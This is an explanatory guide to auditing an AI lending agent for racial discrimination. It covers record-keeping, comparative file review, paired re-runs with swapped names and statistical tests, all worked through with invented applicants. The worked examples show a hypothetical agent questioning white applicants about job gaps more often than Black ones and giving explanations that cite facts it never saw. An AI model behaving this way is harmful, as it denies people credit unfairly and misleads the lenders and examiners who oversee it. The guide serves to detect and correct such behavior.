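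Examiners usually review the twelve months before the examination. They ask whether the lender changed its policy during that time, because decisions made before and after a change may not be comparable. When auditing an agent, the auditor should split the period at every change of model or instructions, even if the lending policy stayed the same.

### Interviewing an underwriter, and the equivalent for an agent

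The OCC handbook includes a long interview guide that begins with questions for the bank's chief underwriter. Examiners ask how many years in a job make income stable, what length of employment gap counts against an applicant, what makes an explanation "good", and what would justify approving someone whose debts exceed the limit. If the files contradict the answers, examiners can hold a second interview and ask about particular applicants.

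An agent will answer all these questions fluently, but if it can see the policy, it may just repeat it. The auditor learns more by reading the material that controls the agent and then testing the agent.

An auditor should first read the agent's instructions, including any that the supplier wrote, and look closely at any examples, because an agent can turn an example into a rule. If the only sample of a good job-gap letter comes with a hospital record, the agent may start asking everybody for hospital records. The auditor should then read the policy documents the agent actually retrieves, which may include an old version still in the folder, and review the tool permissions, which determine what the agent can see and do. Examiners ask which bank staff can see applications with the completed monitoring information, such as race and sex, so the auditor should also check whether any of the agent's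 tools returns those fields.

Test files then show which standard the agent applies. Suppose the example lender's head of underwriting tells the auditor that income from a second job counts after six months, but the policy the agent reads contains only the phrase "stable and likely to continue". The auditor takes the warehouse worker's file, varies how long she has done delivery work, adjusts the bank statements to match, and runs each version 20 times.

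| Months of delivery work | Runs in which the agent counts the income |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 20 |
| 6 | 1 of 20 |
| 8 | 4 of 20 |
| 10 | 11 of 20 |
| 12 | 19 of 20 |
| 18 | 20 of 20 |

The stated standard is six months, but the agent counts the income reliably only after about a year. With her actual eight months of delivery work, the warehouse worker meets the ordinary debt limit in four of the 20 runs and needs an exception in the other 16. The auditor could then replace the delivery work with weekend bookkeeping at the same pay. If the agent counts the bookkeeping income after six months, its decision depends on the kind of work as well as how long she has done it.

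These tests can't detect disparate treatment because they don't vary anything related to race, but they do give the auditor the right standard for comparing files. The checklist for lenders' own reviews in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) includes determining whether actual standards differ from stated ones and basing the evaluation on the actual ones. An auditor who used the six-month figure would find many apparent errors affecting Black and white applicants alike. With the twelve-month standard, the auditor can look for Black applicants with 14 months of delivery work whose income the agent still left out.

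### What the record must contain

For credit scoring systems, the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* tells examiners to obtain the name of the developer, the variables and cutoffs, any recalibration during the period and the number of overrides. Examiners can learn much of how a formula makes decisions from this information, but a lender that uses an AI agent also needs a detailed record of each decision.

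| Record | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the agent saw them | The exact text and images, after any conversion or shortening | A scanner reads $500 of overtime as $50, and the original pay slip looks fine |
| Instructions | The full text in force that day, from lender and supplier | The auditor mistakes a reworded paragraph for a change in applicants |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, with settings for randomness and length | Nobody can run the same agent again |
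| Retrieved documents | The passages, with their dates | The agent used last year's policy and nobody can tell |
| Tool results | Each request and the full reply | A credit report ordered today differs from the original |
| Questions asked | Every message to the applicant and every answer, with times | The auditor can't see who got help |
| Output | The recommendation, calculations, notes and notice | The auditor can't tell which income the agent counted |
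| Human edits | The original, the change, and who made it | An employee's decision looks like the agent's |

The first row matters because a lender's database often holds corrected figures. When examiners consider relying on a bank's own review, they check that the data were accurate and that the decision-makers used them when deciding.

Repeating a decision takes more care than reconstructing it. The auditor should give the agent the stored tool results instead of letting it order a new credit report. Even then, the agent may act differently on the second run, such as by asking the warehouse worker about her savings when it originally asked about her job gap. The record won't contain her answer to the new question, so the auditor can either stop the run there or supply a standard answer. The auditor must treat every file the same way and note which runs were affected.

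Lenders should keep data on race in a separate file linked to the application only by a reference number. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, they may keep such information but may use it to evaluate an application only where Regulation B permits.

### When a supplier controls the agent

Many lenders will rent an agent from a software company, which may replace the model without telling them. Suppose that happened at the example lender on July 1. Here is one way its annual figures could have come about:

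| Period | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 150 of 500 (30%) | 450 of 1,500 (30%) |
| July to December | 210 of 500 (42%) | 450 of 1,500 (30%) |
| Whole year | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) |

The old version had no gap, and the new one has a gap of 12 points. An auditor who saw only the annual figures would underestimate the problem by half and might spend weeks on files from the wrong version. The applicants could also have changed in July, so the auditor should run the new version on files from the first half of the year, which is possible only if the lender kept those files in full.

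If the supplier treats its instructions to the agent as a trade secret or deletes its logs after 30 days, the lender may be unable to show whether the agent ever saw an applicant's letter. Outsourcing doesn't remove the lender's responsibility. Under the FDIC procedures, a lender may be in violation if it takes part in transactions in which it knew, or reasonably should have known, that another party was discriminating. Examiners may also request a list of service providers and any fair lending commitments the lender requires of them. The framework the OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November covers vendor risk and auditability.

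The lender's contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or instructions, provide complete logs, and keep old versions available for re-runs. The lender should also run a fixed set of test files every week, since a sudden shift in the results may reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce. If the supplier refuses access, the lender can still record everything it sends to the agent and gets back, but it won't see the supplier's instructions or the agent's intermediate steps. For decisions this important, that is a good reason to choose another supplier.

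### How long to keep the records

Regulation B requires a lender to keep information about a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. If the example lender sent a denial on January 10, 2026, it must keep the file until February 10, 2028. The general period for business credit is 12 months, but the CFPB's small-business data rule requires lenders to keep the records it covers for at least three years. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the relevant records until the matter ends.

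The rule predates AI agents, and how much of an agent's record it covers is open to argument. For applications that don't require a notice, the CFPB text covers "all written or recorded information in its possession concerning the applicant". An agent's notes and messages easily fit that description. A lender could argue that the general instructions and the model version don't, because they don't concern any one applicant, and that a log held only by the supplier may not be in the lender's possession. Relying on either argument would be unwise, because the lender can't explain its own decisions without those records.

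The lender should also keep all the records for longer than the legal minimum of 25 months. Borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes its files at 25 months could face a claim in the fourth year with no evidence of how it treated comparable applicants.

The OCC's *Rescission of 12 CFR 27, 'Fair Housing Home Loan Data System'* (2026) removed one data rule for national banks, but the 25-month period still applies to them. In the European Union, the AI Act will require lenders to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

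### The privilege for self-tests

A lender may hesitate to look for discrimination if a plaintiff could later use the results against it. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act offer some protection through a privilege for self-tests. The OCC handbook defines a self-test as a program, practice or study that a lender designs and uses specifically to assess its compliance with fair lending law. The test must also create data that the lender couldn't get or derive from its loan files and other credit records. The standard example is sending testers who pose as borrowers.

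The privilege covers the report, the results and many related records, but not the loan files, the fact that the lender ran a test, or the test's method and dates. If a test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only by taking appropriate corrective action. It must also keep the records of the test for 25 months, according to a retention chart in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication.

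A review that uses only existing records is a self-evaluation, which that privilege does not cover. Sorting the agent's 4,000 decisions by race is therefore unprotected, however sophisticated the statistics are.

Re-running the agent on past files falls between the two, and the examination procedures don't address it. The lender's best argument is that a re-run, like a tester's visit, produces a decision that didn't exist before. A plaintiff would answer that the new decision derives from an old loan file. That answer is strongest when the auditor submits the file unchanged and the agent repeats its earlier decision. It is much weaker when the auditor changes the applicant's name, because the lender's records don't show how the agent would have treated her under a different name. Paired re-runs and invented test files therefore probably qualify, but it is doubtful that unchanged re-runs do.

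The purpose of the tests also matters, because a lender that runs the same tests every week to check the software's reliability would struggle to argue that it designed them specifically to assess fair lending compliance. It is safer to set up the fair lending tests separately and to write a plan stating their purpose and method before the first run.

Examiners should not request privileged results, but a lender that volunteers them loses the privilege. In return, it may get a shorter examination, because examiners can skip work that the lender has already done reliably. Before relying on that work, they check a sample, generally 10% of the files in each group and no more than 50. A confirmed violation is not exempt from referral to the Justice Department just because the lender found it first.

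## Comparing files

The six-point gap in the example lender's denial rates doesn't show whether the agent treated any particular person unfairly. To find out, an auditor compares the file of a denied Black applicant with that of an approved white applicant who was no better qualified, and looks for a legitimate reason for the different results. Examiners call this a comparative file review. The OCC's *Comptroller's Handbook, Fair Lending* (2023) describes its purpose as comparing how the bank decided for each group, rather than checking whether each decision was correct.

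The 2009 interagency procedures are still the current edition, according to *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026) by RATA Associates, which sells fair lending software. RATA also notes that software companies often call file comparison "matched-pair testing", but in the OCC handbook that phrase means sending testers who pose as possible applicants, before any file exists.

A lender can't count on an examiner to make these comparisons. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that in 2020 the OCC supervised more than 1,000 banks and carried out 63 of its annual fair lending examinations.

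### Drawing the sample

Examiners start with two samples from the same product and period: denials from the protected group and approvals from the control group. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* sets these sizes for decisions to approve or deny:

| Files in the period | Minimum to review | Maximum to review |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-group denials: 5–50 | All | 50 |
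| Protected-group denials: 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| Protected-group denials: over 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Control-group approvals: 20–50 | 20 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 50 |
| Control-group approvals: 51–250 | 51 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 125 |
| Control-group approvals: over 250 | 100 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 300 |

For interest rates and other terms, examiners compare approvals in both groups and need fewer files:

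| Files in the period | Minimum to review | Maximum to review |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-group approvals: 5–25 | All | 25 |
| Protected-group approvals: 26–100 | 26 | 50 |
| Protected-group approvals: over 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Control-group approvals: 20–50 | 20 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 50 |
| Control-group approvals: 51–250 | 40 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 75 |
| Control-group approvals: over 250 | 60 | 5 times the protected-group sample, up to 100 |

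Within each range, the examiner reads more files where the risk is higher and fewer where the lender has a strong compliance program. If all the example lender's files were for one type of loan, the sample would contain 75 to 150 of the 360 denials of Black applicants and 100 to 300 of the 2,100 approvals of white applicants. The lender's volumes are far above the maximums. Under FDIC procedures, examiners then shorten the review period, while OCC examiners ask the agency's statisticians for a model.

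Examiners generally include every exception to the lender's standards in the sample. The example lender has exceptions in 900 files a year, which could fill the sample by themselves. Examiners may also count an incomplete application as a denial if the applicant didn't answer a request for information about something that could have justified a denial. An audit of an agent should adopt that rule from the start, so that the comparison includes applicants who gave up.

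### Finding the marginal files

Examiners then discard the clear cases and keep the marginal ones. The clear cases are denied applicants so weak that the lender is unlikely to have approved anyone like them, and approved applicants whose flaws are too minor to justify a denial. At the example lender, fixed rules have already removed the clearest cases, so a larger share of the agent's files should be marginal than at an ordinary bank.

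The *Appendix* lists signs of a marginal denial, including these:

- the applicant came close to the requirement named in the denial notice
- someone else might reasonably have accepted the applicant's explanation, for instance of a break in employment
- the lender didn't take reasonable steps to get missing information
- the lender decided quickly on a point that normally takes longer
- the applicant has already managed housing payments as high as the new loan would require

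Some denied applications look hopeless but are marginal. An applicant whose debt payments take up 50% of income, against a guideline of 36%, might easily qualify if they used savings to pay off a car loan or if the lender counted their part-time earnings.

Marginal approvals include those where the applicant only just met the standard, where the lender waived a requirement or a deadline, and where the lender helped the applicant qualify. Examiners select denials and approvals together, going back and forth between the two, so that "marginal" means the same thing in both. If they find few marginal approvals, they read more files. If it turns out that the lender hardly ever approves marginal applicants from the control group, its marginal denials are unlikely to involve disparate treatment.

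The auditor gives each marginal file a row in a spreadsheet, listing the applicant's income, debts, credit score, any reason for denial, and comments on any help the applicant received. If an AI agent handled the file, the auditor can write those comments from the logged messages.

### Benchmarks and overlaps

Examiners then rank the denied applicants separately for each reason for denial. The **benchmark** is the denied applicant from the protected group who came closest to meeting the relevant requirement. An **overlap** is an approved control-group applicant who appears no better qualified than the benchmark. Examiners also compare each overlap with the other denied applicants in the ranking to look for more overlaps.

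Suppose the agent denied four marginal Black applicants because of gaps in their employment history of 5, 6, 8 and 14 months. It approved four otherwise similar white applicants with gaps of 2, 3, 6 and 9 months. The denied applicant with the five-month gap is the benchmark, and the approved applicants with gaps of six and nine months are overlaps. The six-month approval also overlaps with the six-month denial, and the nine-month approval also overlaps with the denials at six and eight months. No approved applicant had a gap as long as 14 months, so the lender has to explain the other three denials.

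If every approved applicant is more qualified than the benchmark applicant, the sample contains no unequal decisions for the lender to explain. The OCC handbook makes an exception when the lender helped one group more than the other.

### A comparison worked through

The five-month denial and the six-month approval belong to a bus driver and a dispatcher at a trucking company, both invented:

| | Bus driver (Black) | Dispatcher (white) |
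|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 668 | 655 |
| Debt payments | 44% of income | 45% of income |
| Savings | Three months of loan payments | Two months of loan payments |
| Gap in employment | Five months | Six months |
| What the agent asked about it | Nothing | Requested a letter |
| Explanation | None in the file | Cared for her mother; accepted |
| Time to decision | One day | Six days |
| Decision | Denied for employment history | Approved, with an exception to the 43% limit |

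Both applicants scored between 600 and 700, so the agent decided their applications, and both needed an exception to the debt limit. The bus driver's numbers are all slightly stronger than the dispatcher's. His denial is marginal because the agent never asked for an explanation that might have resolved the problem, and her approval is marginal because she needed both the letter and the exception.

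The agent asked the dispatcher to explain a gap but didn't ask the bus driver, so only the dispatcher's file contains an explanation. Someone who looked only at the finished files might think the agent had a good reason for treating the two differently.

Before examiners compare applicants' qualifications, they correct for differences in how generously the lender calculated them. In an example from the FDIC procedures, a lender counts short-term overtime for a control-group applicant, which lowers her debt ratio to 42%. It leaves out overtime for a protected-group applicant and denies him at 46%, although counting it would have lowered his ratio to 41%. Examiners must apply the same generosity to both, so they use 41% for him.

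The job gap is harder to correct for. Overtime appears on a pay slip, so anyone can recalculate the ratio, but nobody knows what the bus driver's letter would have said, or whether he had a good explanation. The auditor can show that the agent gave the dispatcher a chance it didn't give the driver, but not that the driver would have qualified. The unequal chance is enough to require an answer. Examiners present to management every case in which a denied applicant from the protected group got less help, or less benefit from the lender's discretion, than an approved control-group applicant who was no better qualified.

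The lender needs to correct the unequal help as well as the denial. If it only reverses this denial, the agent may go on asking white applicants about job gaps and turning down Black applicants without asking. Unequal help can also affect people who get their loans. A Black applicant whom the agent approves after four requests for documents has been treated worse than a white applicant whom it approves after one. The OCC handbook notes that a violation may exist in some circumstances even if the bank treated the applicants equally later in the process.

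### Weighing the lender's explanation

The lender should be asked to explain any overlap, and may have a good explanation. OCC examiners put their questions in writing, ask for written replies and have at least two examiners present at discussions. They record every reply, not just the last or the best, because a changed explanation can affect the lender's credibility. Banks can expect questions about agents as well. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve are asking banks hard questions about AI.

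Any explanation for a denial must be one the lender relied on at the time, so an examiner who notices a weakness in the denied applicant's file may not assume that it caused the denial. The lender in the example might now say that it denied the bus driver because his debts exceeded 43% of his income, but his notice didn't give that reason, and the dispatcher's debts were higher.

A lender that says "the agent didn't know his race" has to show that its process kept the decision-maker from learning the applicant's race. If the lender keeps race data for the product, examiners assume that every employee could have taken it into account. They make the same assumption when an ordinary person would recognize the applicant's background from a surname or an address. A complete log can prove that no tool gave the agent the race field, but it usually also proves that the agent read the name and address.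 If either would reveal the applicant's background, examiners can still assume that the agent could have considered race.

If a lender argues that the two files aren't alike, it must name a specific difference that is important enough to justify the different treatment. Examiners then check whether the lender applied it consistently. The example lender might point out that the dispatcher had banked with an affiliated company for 12 years. That explanation fails if the agent denied Black applicants with equally long relationships or approved white applicants who had none. If the lender claims that investors wouldn't have bought the loan, examiners ask to see the text of the investors' requirement.

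Lenders also say that one branch or underwriter was stricter than another. Examiners accept this only if the strict one was strict with both groups, the lenient one was lenient with both, and each served a similar proportion of protected-group applicants. The equivalent for an agent is a change of version. If a strict version denied the bus driver in March and a lenient one approved the dispatcher in August, the lender should identify white applicants with similar gaps whom the strict version denied, and Black applicants whom the lenient version approved.

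A bank may explain a decision by citing something that isn't in the file, such as a detail a loan officer remembers from a phone call. Examiners can't always check whether the bank used such a factor consistently. They may still accept it if the transaction documents show that it existed, a prudent lender would consider it, no other file suggests selective use, and the bank's account is consistent and reasonable. If the bank calls the approval a "character loan", examiners expect specific facts about the applicant. A referral by an important customer can be a legitimate reason, but a "gut feeling" warrants skepticism because it may reflect a stereotype.

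An agent that takes all its information from logged inputs can't draw on an unrecorded phone call. If its explanation for a decision cites a fact about the applicant that isn't in the log, and the log is complete, the agent can't have learned that fact and the explanation is false. If the log is incomplete, the lender can't show that the agent knew the fact.

Examiners reject "it was a close call" as an explanation when the applicants are identical. They may accept it when the applicants have different strengths and weaknesses, because two underwriters might reasonably weigh those differently. The explanation is weaker for the example lender because the same version of its agent made both decisions.

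If a lender says it made a mistake and identifies the mistake, examiners check whether it happened. An agent's log may show, for example, that a scanner misread a date and turned a five-month gap into 15 months. If the lender can't say what went wrong, it has to show that discrimination is the less logical explanation, perhaps with evidence that it lends frequently to the group in question and trains its staff well. Such evidence helps most when the case is isolated and ambiguous.

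**"The decisions are inconsistent for everyone."** Lenders will probably give this explanation most often for an agent's decisions, because those decisions do vary when the same file is re-run. Examiners don't accept it without examples. The lender has to show that Black applicants received the favorable treatment about as often as similar white applicants, and to a comparable degree. If it can, examiners find no violation, but under the OCC handbook they also warn the bank that its inconsistency creates a risk of future discrimination.

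### Re-running both files

To test a claim of inconsistency, the auditor can also resubmit the two original files to the version of the agent that decided them. Suppose the auditor runs each file 50 times and, whenever the agent asks about the job gap, gives it the same letter about caring for a sick parent.

| File | Agent asks about the gap | Agent approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | 6 of 50 runs | 5 of 50 runs |
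| Dispatcher | 44 of 50 runs | 42 of 50 runs |

The difference persists, so the bus driver wasn't simply unlucky. When the agent asked, it approved the bus driver five times out of six and the dispatcher 42 times out of 44. When it didn't ask, it never approved either one. Approval depends mostly on whether the agent asks, so the auditor should examine that choice before examining how the agent reads letters.

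If the agent had asked in about 25 of the 50 runs on each file, random variation between runs could easily explain the original difference. The bus driver would still have lost a loan because of it, and the lender would still have to show that such bad luck is equally common in both groups.

A persistent difference doesn't prove that race caused it. The dispatcher's pay slips might contain a note about family leave that prompts the agent to ask. To separate race from everything else in the files, the auditor has to change one detail at a time.

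### Searching every file

Examiners read a sample of files because reading takes time. Jason Dietrich, an OCC economist, wrote in a working paper that the choice of sample affects how much follow-up each bank receives and perhaps even the examination's conclusions. The example lender's records are electronic, so software can compare all 360 denials of Black applicants with all 2,100 approvals of white applicants, a total of 756,000 pairs. A full comparison may find comparators that a sample would miss.

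Matching software can also turn up bad pairs. Suppose it matches applicants on credit score, debt ratio and job gap but ignores savings. Under the lender's policy, anyone approved with a debt ratio above the 43% limit needs a compensating factor, and for many that will be savings. The software will pair these applicants with denied applicants above the limit who have no savings, as if the two were equals. A search aimed more narrowly at approvals that seem undeserved will more often find people with a strength the software doesn't measure.

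Missing information affects which files look suspicious. *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Dietrich, 2003) used OCC data to test variables that the agency has but outside researchers often lack. Leaving them out had an important effect on both the estimated influence of race and which unusual files the model picked for manual review.

Matching on too much can hide unequal treatment. If the agent wrongly leaves out a Black applicant's overtime and records a debt ratio of 46%, software that matches on the recorded ratio will compare that applicant with white applicants at 46%. It will miss the white applicant whose ratio is lower because the agent counted overtime. Matching on whether a gap was "explained" would hide the bus driver's case in the same way. The auditor should therefore match on what applicants submitted, not on what the agent concluded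 from it.

A third problem is that one odd approval can serve as the comparator for dozens of denials. If an employee overrode the agent to approve a white applicant with a 20-month gap, the software might list 40 overlaps that all come from that one decision. Using a language model to pick similar files is also risky, particularly if it is the model behind the agent, because it may miss the same facts that the agent missed.

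The auditor should therefore settle the matching rules before seeing any pairs, limit how often one file can appear, and have a person read both files in full before treating a pair as evidence. Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) likewise argue in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* that lenders and agencies need manual file review to confirm what mortgage data only suggest. The auditor should also search in reverse, for denied white applicants who were at least as well qualified as approved Black applicants. If such pairs are just as common after allowing for the size of each group, the lender's claim of inconsistency becomes more believable.

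A lender can also use the search before it sends a denial. The *Appendix* permits "second review" programs, which compare proposed denials of protected-group applicants with approvals of similar control-group applicants. The program may check only whether the lender applied its standards uniformly, because applying easier standards to one group would itself be disparate treatment. Reviewing every proposed denial, whatever the applicant's race, is more cautious and costs little extra with software.

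### What a pair can prove

Under the OCC handbook, examiners must treat any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as an apparent violation, even if the comparison involves only two applicants, and must refer it if it violates the Fair Housing Act. If the example lender has no credible explanation for the bus driver's treatment, the auditor can report it without finding a second case. Deciding whether the lender has a pattern or practice of discrimination usually takes a larger sample.

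A lender that finds plausible reasons for ten individual denials hasn't explained a gap across 1,000 applications. The OCC handbook warns examiners not to dismiss statistical results based on a manual review alone. A new factor belongs in the statistical model only if it comes from the bank's policies and affects decisions systematically. *Anatomy of a Fair Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2002) studied a real examination of a large mortgage lender and concluded that statistics and file review complement each other.

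A few striking pairs of files don't establish a rate either. Examiners deliberately sample denials from one group and approvals from the other, so the sample can't show how often either group gets a particular result. Suppose 120 Black applicants and 300 white applicants have job gaps of three to nine months, and an agent asks 80% of each group for a letter. It asks 240 white applicants and doesn't ask 24 Black applicants. That makes 5,760 possible pairs in which the white applicant was asked and the Black applicant wasn't, even though the agent treats the groups alike. If the agent instead asked only 60% of the Black applicants, there would be 11,520 such pairs. An auditor could pick the same three shocking pairs in either case. To tell the two agents apart, the auditor has to count all 420 files, including the Black applicants the agent did ask and the white applicants it didn't.

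## Re-running files with one detail changed

To find out why the agent usually asks the dispatcher about her job gap but not the bus driver about his, the auditor can edit the bus driver's file and submit it again. Suppose 50 runs of each version give these results:

| Version of the bus driver's file | Agent asks about the gap |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 50 runs |
| Name changed to one more common among white Americans | 9 of 50 runs |
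| Original name, with a note about family leave added to a pay slip | 41 of 50 runs |

On this file, the note accounts for most of the difference. Chance could easily produce three extra runs in 50, so the name may have no effect, and the result doesn't suggest that the bus driver's race mattered. The lender still has a problem to fix, because applicants whose employers don't write such notes lose the chance to explain a gap.

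One file can't show how an agent treats Black applicants in general. For that, the auditor does paired re-runs on hundreds of files.

### Where the method comes from

Paired re-runs come from tests with people. A civil rights group might send two testers to the same bank, one Black and one white, with matching incomes and the same questions, and compare how the staff treat them. The testers never match perfectly. For example, one may be more talkative or better dressed.

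Letters avoid that problem. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under names such as Emily and Greg and others under names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with white-associated names drew about 50% more callbacks. But the researchers couldn't have one employer judge the same résumé afresh under another name, so they compared averages across many employers. Unlike an employer or a loan officer, an agent starts each run with no memory of the last, provided the auditor clears any memory the lender has given it.

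Researchers soon used this method to test language models on loan decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen et al., 2024) varied the applicant's race in real mortgage data and found that the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) also found racial gaps, using simulated mortgage applicants. These results are a good reason to test a current agent, but they don't reliably predict what the test will find, because lenders have since moved on to newer models.

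### How to run the test

1. Choose real marginal files. The agent's own behavior is the best guide to which files those are, so the auditor can run each candidate file ten times and keep those that the agent approves in two to eight runs. Those runs shouldn't count in the final comparison, because some files will have looked marginal only by luck. The sample should include files from both Black and white applicants, since the agent may react differently to a name that fits the rest of the file.

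2. Choose the cue. A name is the easiest detail to change, and it can suggest race, sex or national origin. The auditor should use many names for each group, so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result. An address can suggest race through the neighborhood, the cue in the 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026). A house's location also affects its value as security for the loan, so it is safer to change where the applicant lives now than where the new house is. The wording of a letter can suggest that English is the applicant's second language, as long as both versions contain the same facts.

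3. Keep everything else fixed. The applicant's name also appears on pay slips, bank statements and letters. The auditor has to change it everywhere, or the agent may suspect fraud. Both versions need the same model, instructions, stored credit report and standard answers to the agent's questions. They also need the same layout. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, such as lists of fields and full sentences. The format alone changed both the models' accuracy and the gaps between men and women. The auditor should therefore use the format in which the agent receives live applications.

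4. Run each version several times, alternating between them. If all the runs with white-associated names take place on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, a supplier's update on Monday night could look like bias.

5. Compare the results file by file, including the steps before the decision. An agent may approve both versions of a file but demand hospital records for only one of them.

The auditor should also swap one white-associated name for another in some of the files. If this changes the agent's decisions just as much and as lopsidedly, the names have an effect unrelated to race.

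### Testing the difference

Suppose the example lender's auditor picks 1,000 marginal files and runs each one once under a Black-associated name and once under a white-associated name:

| | Denied with white-associated name | Approved with white-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| **Denied with Black-associated name** | 430 | 70 |
| **Approved with Black-associated name** | 40 | 460 |

The agent denies 500 files under the Black-associated names and 470 under the white-associated names. The net effect is 30 more denials, or 3 percentage points.

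To check whether chance could explain it, the auditor can use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 890 files that had the same result under both names and looks only at the other 110. If the names made no difference, each of those files would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 55 to 55. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

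(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, about one time in 20, and reaches 8.2 only about four times in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the names matter but much less sure of the size of their effect.

A smaller test could easily have missed this. With 300 files and the same proportions, an equally biased agent would produce a split of 21 to 12 and a statistic of only 2.5. The auditor needs about 960 files for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

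Running each version 20 times also helps, but the resulting 20,000 pairs aren't independent, because each of the 1,000 files has peculiarities that recur in all its runs. An auditor who treated the pairs as independent could make a trivial difference look certain. The auditor should instead calculate each file's denial rate under each name, subtract one from the other, and test whether the 1,000 differences average zero.

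The 3-point difference applies only to marginal files. If a quarter of the example lender's 1,000 files from Black applicants are marginal, and names make no difference to the rest, the effect comes to seven or eight extra denials a year. Those applicants would still have lost their loans because of their names, but most of the 60-denial gap that prompted the audit would have to come from something else, such as differences in the applicants' finances or the way the agent treats delivery income for everyone.

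### Why the share of flipped decisions does not measure bias

In the example, the decision flips in 11% of files when the name changes. Suppose the auditor also submits the identical files twice under the same white-associated name, and the agent reverses itself on 10% of them, denying 51 only the first time and 49 only the second. Nearly all of the 11% could then be re-run noise, so the auditor should not report that race decided the outcome in 11% of cases. The evidence of bias is the imbalance between the 70 flips in one direction and the 40 in the other, which noise alone would rarely produce.

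Re-run noise can be large. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for discrimination by language models, submitted identical requests repeatedly and compared the scores. Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave the same score only 34.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so 97.3% of the time with its randomness setting at zero. Some noise remains even at that setting, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer. The auditor still has to measure the noise, even though a lender may be able to reduce it.

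An even split can still hide bias, because two opposite biases can cancel out. The agent might be harsher on Black applicants with job gaps and more lenient with Black applicants who work overtime, and the flips could split 55 to 55. To catch this, the auditor can test files with job gaps separately from files with overtime, as long as they planned to do so before seeing the results.

### Comparing six groups at once

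Noise is even more misleading when an auditor compares several groups, such as Black, white and Hispanic men and women, because by chance alone the average gap between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of groups. The numbers on two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of an identical file, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. They have since proved that the ratio is about 2.25 when the names have no effect and the scores follow a bell curve, because six scores then span 2.53 standard deviations on average and two scores differ by 1.13. The ratio would be 1.5 with three groups and 2.73 with ten.

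Approvals and denials have the same problem. Suppose an agent denies a certain file in 10% of runs, whatever the applicant's name. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time. Six runs, one for each group, will not all agree 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). An auditor who attributed these disagreements to the applicant's group would be mistaking random variation between runs for an effect of group.

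The auditor should compare results across six groups with results from six runs of the identical file, and check whether the same groups keep coming out ahead. For the second check, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each set of matched files 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap between group averages as large as the real one. If shuffling often produces such a gap, the real one is weak evidence of bias.

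### What tests of current models have found

**AgentFairBench** found no consistent difference between groups in lending. Morla and colleagues wrote 48 invented profiles, 12 for loans and the rest for hiring and emergency medicine, and presented each under six names, one for each of six groups. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, two of which they tested fully on loans. Depending on the condition, the model had to decide directly, reason first, simulate a discussion between two reviewers, or state whether it wanted more information.

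Despite the benchmark's name, every condition was a single call to a model. The model never opened a bank statement or received an answer to a question, so the results apply to something like the last step of an agent's work and don't cover what an agent might do while gathering evidence.

The lending result is good evidence against a large effect in these models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. With three runs of each loan profile, the test had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the re-run noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting one of 0.5. Claude Haiku also approved 93.8% of the loan profiles that the researchers meant to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the outcome. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent difference. In one condition, Llama's scores spread 2.4 times as widely as expected from noise,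 but no group regularly did better than the others.

An experienced lender who reviewed the loan profiles found them realistic but rated them only 2.92 out of 5 for having enough information. Using real files avoids this problem.

**Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test** (*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, 2026) also found no bias in the decisions. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the white-associated name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-associated name. The difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.83).

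Only 22 of the 1,500 decisions flipped, partly because the researchers always took the answer the model rated higher, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The applications also covered the whole range of credit scores, so many were probably clear denials. If only one in ten was borderline, a bias of 5 percentage points among those would shift the overall rate by half a point, which this test could easily miss.

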